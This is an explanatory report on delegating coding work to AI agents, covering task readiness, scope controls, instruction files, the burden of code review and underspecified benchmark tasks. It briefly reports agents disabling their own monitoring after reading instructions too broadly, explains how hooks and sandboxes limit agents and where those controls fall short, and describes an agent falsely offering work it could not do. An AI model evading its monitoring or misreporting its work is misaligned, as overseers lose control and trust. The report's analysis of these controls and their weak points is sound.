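
### Deciding whether the task is ready

Many teams have a *definition of ready*, a checklist that an item must satisfy before they start work on it. Agile Alliance's *Definition of Ready* dates the first formal description to 2008. It says the checklist helps teams avoid starting work that has no clear completion criteria and gives them an agreed basis for sending back poorly defined requests. Microsoft's *Definition of Ready* suggests building the checklist into the form for new issues.

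Mountain Goat Software's *Definition of Ready* gives a typical example. An item is ready when:

- the team has identified all its acceptance criteria;
- the team has estimated its size and found it small enough;
- the designer has sketched or designed any screens it affects;
- no other team or supplier still has to deliver something first.

The photo task meets the first two conditions. A rough drawing of where the photos go could meet the third, and the fourth might require checking that the club's web host provides enough storage.

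Cohn, who wrote that page, still advises most teams against using such a checklist. He worries that it will prevent any coding from starting until all the design is complete, while a good team does a little design and a little coding at the same time. If a team does want a checklist, he prefers guidelines to rules. For example, screen designs need only be far enough along for the team to settle the remaining questions as it works.

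Cohn was writing about people, who can settle questions after work has started. An agent working in the background often can't, so there is a stronger case for checking the task before handing it over, though the check can be quick. Aalto University's check is to read the task from the viewpoint of the person who will later write its tests. The task isn't ready if that person can't tell what the correct behaviour is.

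The opinion article *Is Your Product Backlog Ready for the AI Agents?* (2026), published by Scrum.org, claims that an agent given an ordinary user story will fail, and that each item for an agent needs exact data formats and a list of prohibitions. It offers no evidence for this. OpenAI's guide says that Codex often does well on hard problems even with an imperfect prompt, and that clear prompts mainly make the results more reliable. OpenAI has a product to promote, but its claim fits better with what agents can now do. Most of this preparation is unnecessary for very small jobs. Anthropic advises skipping the plan when the requester could describe the whole change in one sentence.

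A task can be ready and still be a poor choice for an agent. GitHub suggests that people consider keeping broad or complex, sensitive, and ambiguous changes for themselves, along with work they want to learn from. As agents improve, fewer changes will be too complex for them. Developers will still have reason to do the work themselves when they want to learn how the upload code works, or when a mistake could leak someone's home address.

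The photo task is a borderline case by GitHub's list, because photos of members are personal information and the deletion rule affects security. The volunteer could write the deletion check by hand and leave the rest to the agent. Since the rule is short and has a test, the volunteer decides to give the agent the whole task and read the deletion check line by line. Keeping the task would have made more sense if it had changed how members sign in.

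### Scope in writing and scope in force

The issue includes an instruction not to change the route-map code, but the agent can still edit the file. Anthropic describes the standing instructions in its agent's project file as advisory and warns that the agent may ignore rules when the file grows too long. The Scrum.org article is wrong to claim that putting a product's goal into an agent's context means the machine "cannot physically execute" code that departs from that goal. An agent can also misjudge what an instruction allows. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had read routine coding instructions as giving broader permission than anyone had meant, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

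Enforced scope relies on software outside the model, which blocks an action whatever the agent has concluded. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a team can add a *hook*, a small script that runs automatically at a set point, to block any edit to a particular folder. A *sandbox* limits which files and network connections the agent's commands can reach. OpenAI's Codex documentation describes a sandbox that typically confines the agent to the project's folder, with network access off by default, and a separate approval policy that sets when the agent must stop and ask. The volunteer could use a hook to protect `uploads/maps.py`, the sign-in code and the two test files. With the network off, the agent also can't download a new library without someone noticing.

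These controls have weak points. Approval requests only work if a person reads them, and according to Anthropic's guide, by the tenth request people are approving them without really checking. Claude Code can instead use a second model to judge which commands look risky, which reduces interruptions, but that model can misjudge. A team can also set a hook that stops the agent from finishing until the tests pass, but Claude Code lets it finish anyway after eight refusals in a row, so the volunteer should run the tests again before merging.

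Permissions control files and commands, but much of a task's scope concerns what the software does. No setting can forbid captions, because the caption code would go in the same new files as the photo code. Locking `uploads/maps.py` doesn't fully protect the route maps either. If the agent lowers the upload limit in the site's general settings, a 12 MB map will stop working even though the locked file hasn't changed. The tests for criterion 7 will catch this only if one of them uploads a map larger than 10 MB.

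## The case for short instructions

The volunteer at the walking club wrote several hundred words before the agent wrote any code. Many developers would have sent the agent the committee's one-line request, looked at the result and corrected it. In April 2026 Thoughtworks described two broad camps among software teams, one that gives agents minimal structure and relies on the agents' improving abilities, and one that favours defined workflows and detailed specifications. The argument for minimal structure rests partly on how people find out what they want and partly on how long instructions affect an agent.

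### Learning from a working version

People often notice a requirement only when they see software that doesn't meet it. The club's issue doesn't mention the order of photos in a report. The committee could reread the issue several times and miss this, but a member who uploads ten photos and sees the summit before the car park will notice straight away.

Brooks recommended early prototypes for this reason. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued more generally that a team can't finish the specification before it starts to build. One reason is that the available technology may force a change. If a programmer stores a stack in a fixed-size block of memory, the stack has a maximum depth that the specification never mentioned. The team may also think of improvements while building. A programmer might make an editor's search command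 from an existing pattern-matching routine that happens to support wildcards, and the team may then add wildcards to the specification.

The same could happen at the club. The agent might display the photos with a ready-made gallery that enlarges a picture to fill the screen. The committee would then find that a 1,024-pixel photo, which is sharp enough beside a paragraph of text, looks blurred on a large monitor. The committee would have had no reason to think about this before the gallery existed.

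Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, objected to specifications more bluntly in a message quoted in *It's official...specs are "bad"* (2005). He called them "dangerously wrong" and compared them to scientific theories, which are only approximations if they don't match experiments. He thought programmers should ignore the document when it disagrees with the real system.

### When the specification becomes the program

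The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that trying to answer every question in advance saves a requester no work, because a specification precise enough to produce working software reliably has to turn into code or something close to it. Gonzalez's example is Symphony, a program for managing coding agents that OpenAI presents as generated from a written specification. That specification lists database fields one by one and includes blocks of pseudocode. It gives the delay before retry *n* as the smaller of 10,000 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ milliseconds and a maximum, normally 300,000, so the program waits 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and then 300 seconds before each later retry. Anyone who can write that rule could write it in a programming language with about the same effort.

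Even with this much detail, Claude Code failed to produce a working version of Symphony when Gonzalez asked it to build one from the document in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a request to create an empty repository. One attempt with an agent from early 2026 is weak evidence about current agents. Gonzalez also points to YAML, a format for configuration files. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with a set of tests, yet most programs that read YAML don't fully conform to it.

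Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal specification, replied in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* that a specification corresponds to the set of all programs that satisfy it. Each new requirement makes the set smaller. The requester can stop adding requirements once every reasonable program left in the set would be acceptable, which may be long before only one is left. Someone who doesn't care about Symphony's exact delays could write "wait longer after each failure, up to five minutes", and countless formulas would be acceptable.

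Wayne is right that a specification can be sufficient without being complete. Symphony's document is only a sixth as long as OpenAI's code. But to know when to stop adding detail, the requester has to know which programs they would object to among those the specification still allows, and people often find that out by using one.

### Trying versions instead of predicting them

When a first version took a team three months, it made sense to spend two weeks predicting what users would want. An agent may produce one in an hour, so the work now mainly takes up the requester's time.

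Suppose an attempt based on a short request has a chance *p* of being acceptable, and the requester needs time *c* to judge each attempt. If the agent keeps trying until one is acceptable, the requester judges 1/*p* attempts on average, which takes time *c*/*p*. Writing a specification takes time *s* and raises the chance to *q*, so the average total time is *s* + *c*/*q*. The specification saves time only if *s* is less than *c*(1/*p* − 1/*q*).

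In the earlier example of a request with ten open choices, settling five of them raised the chance of a fully correct result from about 35% to 59%, which saves about 1.2 attempts. That saving is worth only about six minutes of writing if the requester can judge an attempt in five minutes, but about 70 minutes if judging takes an hour. Real requesters also explain what was wrong, so the second attempt is usually better than the first, which strengthens the case for the short request. But the calculation assumes the requester recognises a bad attempt.

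Critics of spec-driven development often compare it to *waterfall*, an older way of running projects in which a team finishes all the requirements, then the design, then the code, and users see nothing until the end. The software company Marmelab made the comparison in the title of a 2025 article, *Spec-Driven Development: The Waterfall Strikes Back*. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, replied that waterfall's problems were the years between the specification and the finished product and the difficulty of changing course, not the detailed specifications. If a team can write a specification in the morning and have an agent build it by the evening, the comparison doesn't hold.

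The case for short instructions is stronger when longer documents slow the work down. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit's documents for a medium-sized feature repeated each other and the existing code. Böckeler never finished that feature, and thought she could have built it with ordinary AI-assisted coding in the time it took to run Spec Kit and review its output. She would rather have reviewed code than all those documents. She also suspected they gave a false sense of control, since the agent ignored some instructions and took others too far.

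The experience reminded Böckeler of model-driven development, in which teams generated code from diagrams or specialised languages. The approach never caught on for business software because it added too much overhead and too many constraints. Natural language removes some of these constraints, but Böckeler worries that treating the specification as the source could combine the old inflexibility with the unpredictability of language models.

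Agents have improved greatly since she tried the tools in September 2025, but someone still has to read the documents. Some teams at Thoughtworks reduced the reading by changing Spec Kit's templates to produce fewer files. Checking against a specification may not uncover enough bugs to justify the reading time. InfoQ reports that it made reviewers more confident but no better at finding bugs, and that it added time and cost.

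### Whether better models need less guidance

In November 2025 Thoughtworks suggested that the makers of these tools may be relearning a "bitter lesson", that handcrafting detailed rules for AI doesn't scale. The phrase comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more computing power keep outperforming methods built on human knowledge. A team may write ten rules to stop its agent making a mistake that the next model doesn't make, and the rules then only take up space.

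OpenAI recently moved in this direction with its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The October revision drops most of the style rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. OpenAI has to rely on that judgement because it can't foresee every conversation its models will have, but a requester handing over a single task can foresee much more. OpenAI also wants the model to stay faithful to human intent, and an agent can't use good judgement to work out what one particular committee decided about deleting photos.

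Strong models still benefit from knowing facts about their environment. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) applies the bitter lesson to agents that work with data. The researchers had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol write itself notes in advance to improve its accuracy, and the notes raised its accuracy on new tasks by 19 percentage points. This partly supports short instructions, because nobody had to write the notes by hand, but an agent can only collect facts that are available to it.

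### Why more text can hurt

Long instructions can also make an agent less reliable. *CORVUS* (2026) cites studies in which models overlooked information in the middle of long prompts, or performed worse on longer input even when they retrieved everything they needed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test of nine models on eight tasks that required understanding long code. Performance fell substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although the models could accept 128,000 to a million.

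More recent work suggests that the length of an agent's *context*, the text the model works from, isn't the main reason agents fail at long jobs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares agents working with normal, padded and compressed contexts. Padding and compression both lowered success. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by a similar amount with normal context (about 36%) and padded context (33%), but by 50% with compressed context. In coding, *ProgramDistill* (2026) similarly reports that tasks needing more dependent repairs were harder, even among runs with similar context lengths.

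The club's issue is less than a thousand tokens long, so these results are no reason to shorten it. They matter more for teams that keep adding to their instructions. Thoughtworks found that some of its teams had kept adding instructions until their agents became less reliable. One team moved reusable guidance into separate files that the agent loads only when it needs them.

Outdated text is a different problem, and even one line of it can mislead an agent. Eisele, writing for O'Reilly, describes a context that holds half-valid examples, plans an agent wrote three sessions earlier, and a design document about parts of the program that no longer exist. The agent can't tell whether a paragraph is a current requirement, a historical note, or something the code has already replaced.

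### Experiments with instruction files

Many teams keep standing instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Researchers can test both problems by changing or removing this file while keeping the task the same.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. For example, the file might require one way of printing progress messages while every part of the program used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices, the opposite of what Torvalds recommended. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex changed working code to fit the outdated file in 20 of its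 80 runs, breaking existing tests in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. AI companies train models to give tool output less authority so that malicious text in a file or web page can't take control of the model. When the researchers added a sentence giving existing code precedence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. In every project, though, the file was the outdated source. If a team has just adopted a new convention and is still converting its old code, the same sentence would probably make the agent copy the old style.

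Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied outdated lines from the instruction files of three real projects, using 22 bug-fixing tasks and 732 runs. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that the developers had since moved. Agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. In almost half of the runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests, but the command appeared to succeed because of how the agent had shortened the output. The agents recovered and fixed nearly every bug, so success rates alone would have hidden the problem. Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run, and no agent corrected the file. Correcting the line removed the extra calls. Deleting it kept agents away from the old folder in most runs, but Sonnet still needed as many calls as with the outdated line, because it had to work out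 how to run the tests.

Accurate files have a smaller effect than their popularity suggests. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard set of real GitHub issues, and on 138 new tasks from 12 projects that already had such files. Files written by a model lowered success slightly and raised costs by 20% to 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised success by 2.4% on average and raised costs by up to 19%. Both changes in success could be due to chance. The agents did follow the files; for example, they used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the codebase didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner.

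Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without an AGENTS.md file. The file cut the median running time from 99 to 70 seconds and median output by 17%. The researchers didn't measure whether the code was correct.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested correctness with two agents, 17 tasks and 288 runs. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, so it can't rule out a useful benefit. The near misses are more informative, because the agents mostly failed by implementing something badly, which no fact in the file would have prevented. The clearest benefit came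 from a project whose file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though on only five tasks.

How a team writes its guidance file may matter more than whether it has one. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, had a model invent practice bugs, try to fix them and revise the guidance where the attempts failed. A small open model solved 25.5% of SWE-bench tasks without guidance, 28.3% with a generic file and 33.0% with the revised one, which was at most 3,000 characters long. The revised guidance helped the model reach the right file and submit a usable change, but the changes it submitted were no more accurate. Stronger agents may need less of this help.

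These experiments support keeping standing instructions short, accurate and limited to what the agent can't easily find in the code. They don't show that a vague task is good enough, because the agents already had clear tasks and the researchers were testing what the instruction file added. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the issues for their new tasks into detailed descriptions that included the expected behaviour, and Lulla and colleagues gave their agent descriptions that included acceptance criteria.

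### The right amount, for a limited time

Eisele already accepts much of the case against long specifications, as his U-shaped cost curve shows. For exploratory work he would set boundaries and leave the outcome open, stating what must be true, what must not happen and which decisions still need a person. He also thinks a specification should expire, so he advises deleting most of it once the code and tests exist.

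After the volunteer merges the photo feature, for example, the tests will cover the size limits and the code will show how the site stores the files. The volunteer can then delete the instructions on both from any document the agent will read again. The volunteer should keep the explanation of why committee members can't delete other people's photos, because the code shows the rule but not the reason for it. Without that explanation, a later agent might mistake the missing administrator rights for an oversight and add them.

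Well-designed code can replace more of the instructions. If a function has a clear name, accepts only valid input and rejects an oversized photo with the message "the limit is 10,000,000 bytes", an agent can learn the rule from the code. If the function only returns "upload failed", someone has to write the rule down elsewhere and keep it up to date.

### The reply from those who specify first

Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that programmers had produced good software both by writing a specification first and by building a prototype first. They suggested that both methods work because programmers are thinking carefully through the problem for the second time when they write the real program. But with a coding agent, the requester may not have thought it through even once. The agent built the prototype, so the requester learns from it only by studying it closely. Leslie Lamport, who created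 the specification language TLA+, argues in *Who Builds a House without Drawing Blueprints?* that thinking about the problem, and not just the code, leads to better solutions.

Trying and correcting also works only if someone notices the error. Anyone at the club can see that the photos are in the wrong order, but not that a photo file still contains the location of a member's kitchen or that the server lets any signed-in user delete any photo.

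Some errors show only after weeks of real use. The club's site might work well with the volunteer's six test photos, then run out of storage in the middle of the summer. The volunteer can fix that in an afternoon. But if the committee decides in December that it wants a printed calendar after all, the site will already have shrunk all the year's photos and deleted the originals, and changing the code won't bring them back.

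## The case that review is the real constraint

Someone has to decide whether to accept an agent's work, however long or short the request was. Agents have made writing code much faster, but people read it no faster than before. On the third view of delegation, a team can therefore deliver only as fast as its members can become confident that each change is right.

### Why review used to keep pace

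Osmani (2026) says in *Agentic Code Review* that code review worked because of a "happy accident of relative speed". Writing code took longer than reading it, at least when an experienced engineer checked a junior colleague's work, so reviewers kept up without anyone planning for it. They also learned how the whole system fitted together by reading each other's changes. Now an agent can write a thousand lines, often good ones, in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph.

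A reviewer has to notice what is missing from the code as well as read what is there. In the walking club's photo feature, the most dangerous fault would be a server that deletes a photo without checking who uploaded it. No line in the diff would look wrong, because the fault is the missing check.

The argument applies mainly to teams. Osmani thinks a developer working alone on a new project with no users can rely heavily on tests, while a team that will maintain its code for years has much more to lose from a careless merge.

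One of Osmani's figures is weaker than it looks because it combines two different comparisons. Using data from the analytics company GitClear, he argues that developers now produce about four times the code for a tenth more value, and that people have to review all of it. The fourfold figure compares daily AI users with non-users, while the gain of roughly 12% compares the daily users' output with their own a year earlier. Some of the daily users probably wrote more code than their colleagues even before they had AI.

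### How a queue builds up

A small rise in the number of pull requests can make them wait much longer for review. Suppose one engineer does all of a team's reviews and sets aside 25 hours a week for them. The team submits 40 pull requests a week, and each takes half an hour to review on average, so reviews take 20 hours, or 80% of the available time. If the team starts using agents and submits 25% more pull requests, reviews take all 25 hours.

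Waiting becomes a problem well before that point. In a standard model of a queue, the average wait before a review starts is busy/(1 − busy) times the length of an average review, where "busy" is the share of the available time that reviews take up. At 80% busy, the wait is 0.8/0.2, or 4 times the length of an average review, and at 95% it is 0.95/0.05, or 19 times.

| Pull requests per week | Share of time busy | Average wait, in reviews | Average wait, in reviewing hours |
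|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 45 | 90% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 47.5 | 95% | 19 | 9.5 |
| 49 | 98% | 49 | 24.5 |
| 50 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The engineer sets aside five hours a day, so a pull request that used to wait part of a day now waits nearly two days at 95%. Waits grow this quickly because work arrives unevenly. On a quiet morning the engineer has nothing to review, and can't save that time for the afternoon when six pull requests arrive together. The busier the engineer is on average, the less spare time they have to clear the backlog.

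Larger pull requests have the same effect as more of them. If the number of pull requests rises by only 10% but each one also takes 10% longer to review, the engineer goes from 80% to 96.8% busy, and the average wait is about as long as 30 reviews take.

The model simplifies a good deal. It assumes that pull requests arrive randomly and independently, that a single reviewer takes them in order, and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It gives long-run averages, so a busy fortnight won't produce the full predicted wait. The queue is shorter when several equally busy reviewers share it, though waits still climb steeply as reviewers near 100% busy. The model also assumes that people don't change their behaviour, but a team with a long queue may move people from coding to reviewing, read less carefully or merge some changes unread.

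### What happens inside companies

The best evidence on how teams respond comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used records from an engineering analytics platform to compare firms before and after they adopted AI tools, making use of differences in when firms adopted them. The August version covers 718 firms. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached finished software, and Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall to review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

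Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports figures from the November version, which covers 655 firms. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%, while resolved issues rose by 13.7%, a result the researchers consider borderline. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer grew by about 60%, and the review itself by about 59%.

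Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams approve the extra code without reading it properly. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper. The firms had put an estimated 43.4% more labour into review and 22.7% less into coding, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. He now thinks the delay is a sign that review is working, since reviewers are catching poor changes and sending them back. He adds that firms that pay for an analytics platform are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports doesn't measure outages.

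Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, because new employees need time to learn the code. In the same data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms picked reviewers at random. A five-year simulation projects that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. That potential gain explains why companies want faster review so badly, though the figure is a model projection.

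The load can be heavier at very large companies. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) cites data from Meta, where changes per developer rose by 51% over a year and the number of significant lines in each change merged by a person rose by 106%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as many significant lines as a year earlier (1.51 × 2.06 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and reviewers in some large groups have thousands of changes waiting.

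Vendor data suggests that some teams do stop reading the code. Osmani cites a March 2026 report by Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which teams that moved from low to high AI use merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review. He thinks reviewers fell behind and merging unread code became normal without anyone deciding on it.

AI review tools haven't removed the review queue. According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the firms in the November data had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing. In a survey with 2,590 responses at a large software company, developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the number of pull requests (Murphy-Hill, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). This is only a correlation, and the developers with the longest queues may have been the most eager to try the tools.

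### What engineers say

In November 2026 LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, released a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool. Of the 377 engineers and managers surveyed in the United States and Europe, 325 finished it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had become larger. Review cycles had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%.

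The answers also suggest that many reviewers approve code they only partly understand. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail. Another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

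Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code the same agents had written. Many of these organisations must also have people read the code, given the 82% figure. Only 14% had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently, and 68% said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed a closer look.

A company that sells review tools benefits if people believe review is the bottleneck. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes research for another vendor, Undo, which sells tools for tracing the causes of faults. That research found that the main bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Each survey supports the need for its sponsor's product.

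Madrona's *On to the Next Bottleneck* reports a survey by an investment firm that asked where bottlenecks had moved. Time in the review queue was the most common answer, at 57%, followed by the clarity of specifications or requirements, at 49%. Respondents could evidently choose both, and both were well ahead of the other answers. These results weaken the claim that only one of them is the real constraint.

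### What open-source projects record

Public repositories let researchers count reviews instead of asking about them, but the counts are easy to misread. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. However, in projects where the researchers could compare agents with people, 71% of agents' pull requests had a review, compared with 65% of people's. A person visibly took part in about 30% of cases for both. A missing review also doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a maintainer may read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

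The clearest difference was that about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. Some of the comments that look like review are therefore from requesters who are still directing the work.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. But agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author.

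Reviewing an agent's code takes slightly more discussion than reviewing a person's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that conversations were 11.8% longer when a person reviewed an agent's code. The baseline was only 1.76 comments, so that is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The agent's own replies count towards the total, and some waste the reviewer's time. In one conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent admitted that it couldn't create one.

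Open-source maintainers have a further problem, because anyone can send them a change. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 294 widely used projects. It used a statistical model of weekly activity in 2023 and 2024 to project activity in 2025, then compared the projection with what happened. Pull requests were 6.8% above the projection, and the share merged was 1.06% below it. For people who contributed to a project only once, the share merged was 18.18% below the projection.

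The extra pull requests came to about 520 a week, or fewer than two per project on average. Only about 25 of them came from one-time contributors, so regular contributors made nearly all of them. This doesn't fit the common account that projects are being flooded by one-time contributors, though those contributors' work does seem to have become less useful. The study has no comparison group and didn't identify which pull requests involved AI, so other changes in 2025 may explain part of the result.

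Even so, 6.8% can matter to a busy maintainer. In the queue example, it would move the engineer from 80% to about 85% busy and lengthen the average wait by almost half. Some projects have had far worse problems. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for security reports in January 2026, after AI-written reports cut the valid share from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. They had to read every report to find the few real ones.

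### The filter before the code

Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, links the pressure on reviewers to the decline of backlog refinement. He told Kerner that product managers used to refine the backlog because engineers' time was expensive, but that anyone can now turn an idea into code, so "review is the only gate left".

Refinement made requests clearer, but it also eliminated some of them. When each feature took the walking club's volunteer a weekend, the committee had to choose between albums, captions and a photo competition. With an agent, the volunteer could have pull requests for all three to review by the evening, and one might be for a competition that nobody would enter. A good specification would make that pull request easier to review, but the volunteer would save more time if the committee dropped the idea.

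Gill overstates the change when he says the gate is gone, since a team can still decide what to build before it starts an agent. But the time an engineer would need to build something no longer forces the team to make that decision. The time needed to review it could, if the people making requests had to take that time into account.

Requests that do go ahead can reach the reviewer with too little explanation. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues built a theory of code review from thousands of blog posts and online discussions, which offer practitioners' opinions rather than measurements. A recurring complaint was that nobody can say why an agent wrote code the way it did. The reviewer has to reconstruct the intent before judging whether the code achieves it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, likewise point out that a correct change can be hard to review if the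 reasons for it are missing.

### The reply from those who specify first

People who favour specifications can accept that review is slow but argue that unclear tasks are part of the reason. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues again for enough specification to make correctness checkable. Suppose the volunteer sees an upload limit of 10 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes in the agent's code. Without a specification, the volunteer has to work out whether the committee meant that by 10 MB. The club's issue sets the limit at 10,000,000 bytes, so the volunteer can see at once that the code is wrong, and the test for a file one byte over the limit will probably have caught the error already.

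Small savings of this kind matter most when reviewers have almost no spare time. If the engineer in the queue example is busy 95% of the time and each review becomes a tenth shorter, the engineer's busy time drops to 85.5%, and the average wait falls from nine and a half hours to under three.

A clear task can also reduce the number of reviews. In the earlier example of a request with ten open choices, settling five of them saved about 1.2 attempts per accepted change, and each attempt would have needed a review. This assumes that the reviewer catches every wrong guess, which a tired reviewer won't. Unclear tasks could explain why Chen and Stratton found that reviewers sent back a larger share of changes after firms adopted agents, but their records of pull requests and resolved issues don't show how well anyone had described the tasks.

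Murphy-Hill's survey gives the reply some support. Developers rated shifting the burden of review to the people who prepare the change among the most useful strategies. They also valued getting support and resources for review from their organisation, and directing reviewers' attention to what matters most. Neither of these last two strategies depends on a better task description.

The specification can also add to the reviewer's work, as Böckeler found with Spec Kit's documents. The club's issue is more likely to save time because it fits on a page and most of its criteria run as tests. The volunteer still has to read the rest of the diff, since the agent may have changed something none of the eight criteria cover.

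## How much agent failure comes from the task description

The specify-first view implies that many failures would disappear if requesters supplied the missing requirements and changed nothing else. Few failures would disappear if agents can already work out most of what they need from the code. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks with the requesters' original descriptions and 30 with complete ones. Incomplete descriptions then account for 10 of the 40 failures, or 25%. Researchers have rarely made this comparison directly, so most estimates come from faults in coding benchmarks and records of rejected pull requests.

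### How a benchmark judges a change

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that a computer can mark. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub issues that developers have already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the developers' solution or the tests, which come from the same pull request. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The others already pass, and check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if its change passes every test.

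This works when the tests check what the issue asks for. But the developers wrote the issue for each other, often as a short complaint whose details they settled in discussion. They wrote the tests for the particular change they merged. A task is *underspecified* when its description omits a requirement that the result will be judged on. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks by having three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 problems it kept became SWE-bench Verified.

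### Tests of things nobody asked for

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. Its model o3 had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

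One of the problems comes from Pylint, a set of tools for checking Python code. A user complains that its diagram-drawing program ignores type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. For `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention that function. An agent could call its function `read_type_hint`, produce exactly the diagram the user wanted and still fail, because Python reports an import error before it runs any tests in the file that imports `get_annotation`.

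The user wanted a better diagram, and a human reviewer would probably have accepted either name, so it would be unfair to blame the user's description for this failure. A requester needs to specify a function's name only if other code depends on it. Most of the 35.5% therefore comes from faulty marking and is weak evidence of how often agents disappoint the people they work for.

The second example is closer to a mistake a requester might make. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` that finds numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function omits the answer 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. For example, the result of `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

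An agent can fix the missing 0 without much trouble. But the developers' pull request resolved three issues, and also made the function work when *p* is a composite number such as 15. The benchmark's description mentions only the missing 0, although its tests cover all three issues. OpenAI's models often correctly fixed the missing 0 but failed the tests for the other two issues.

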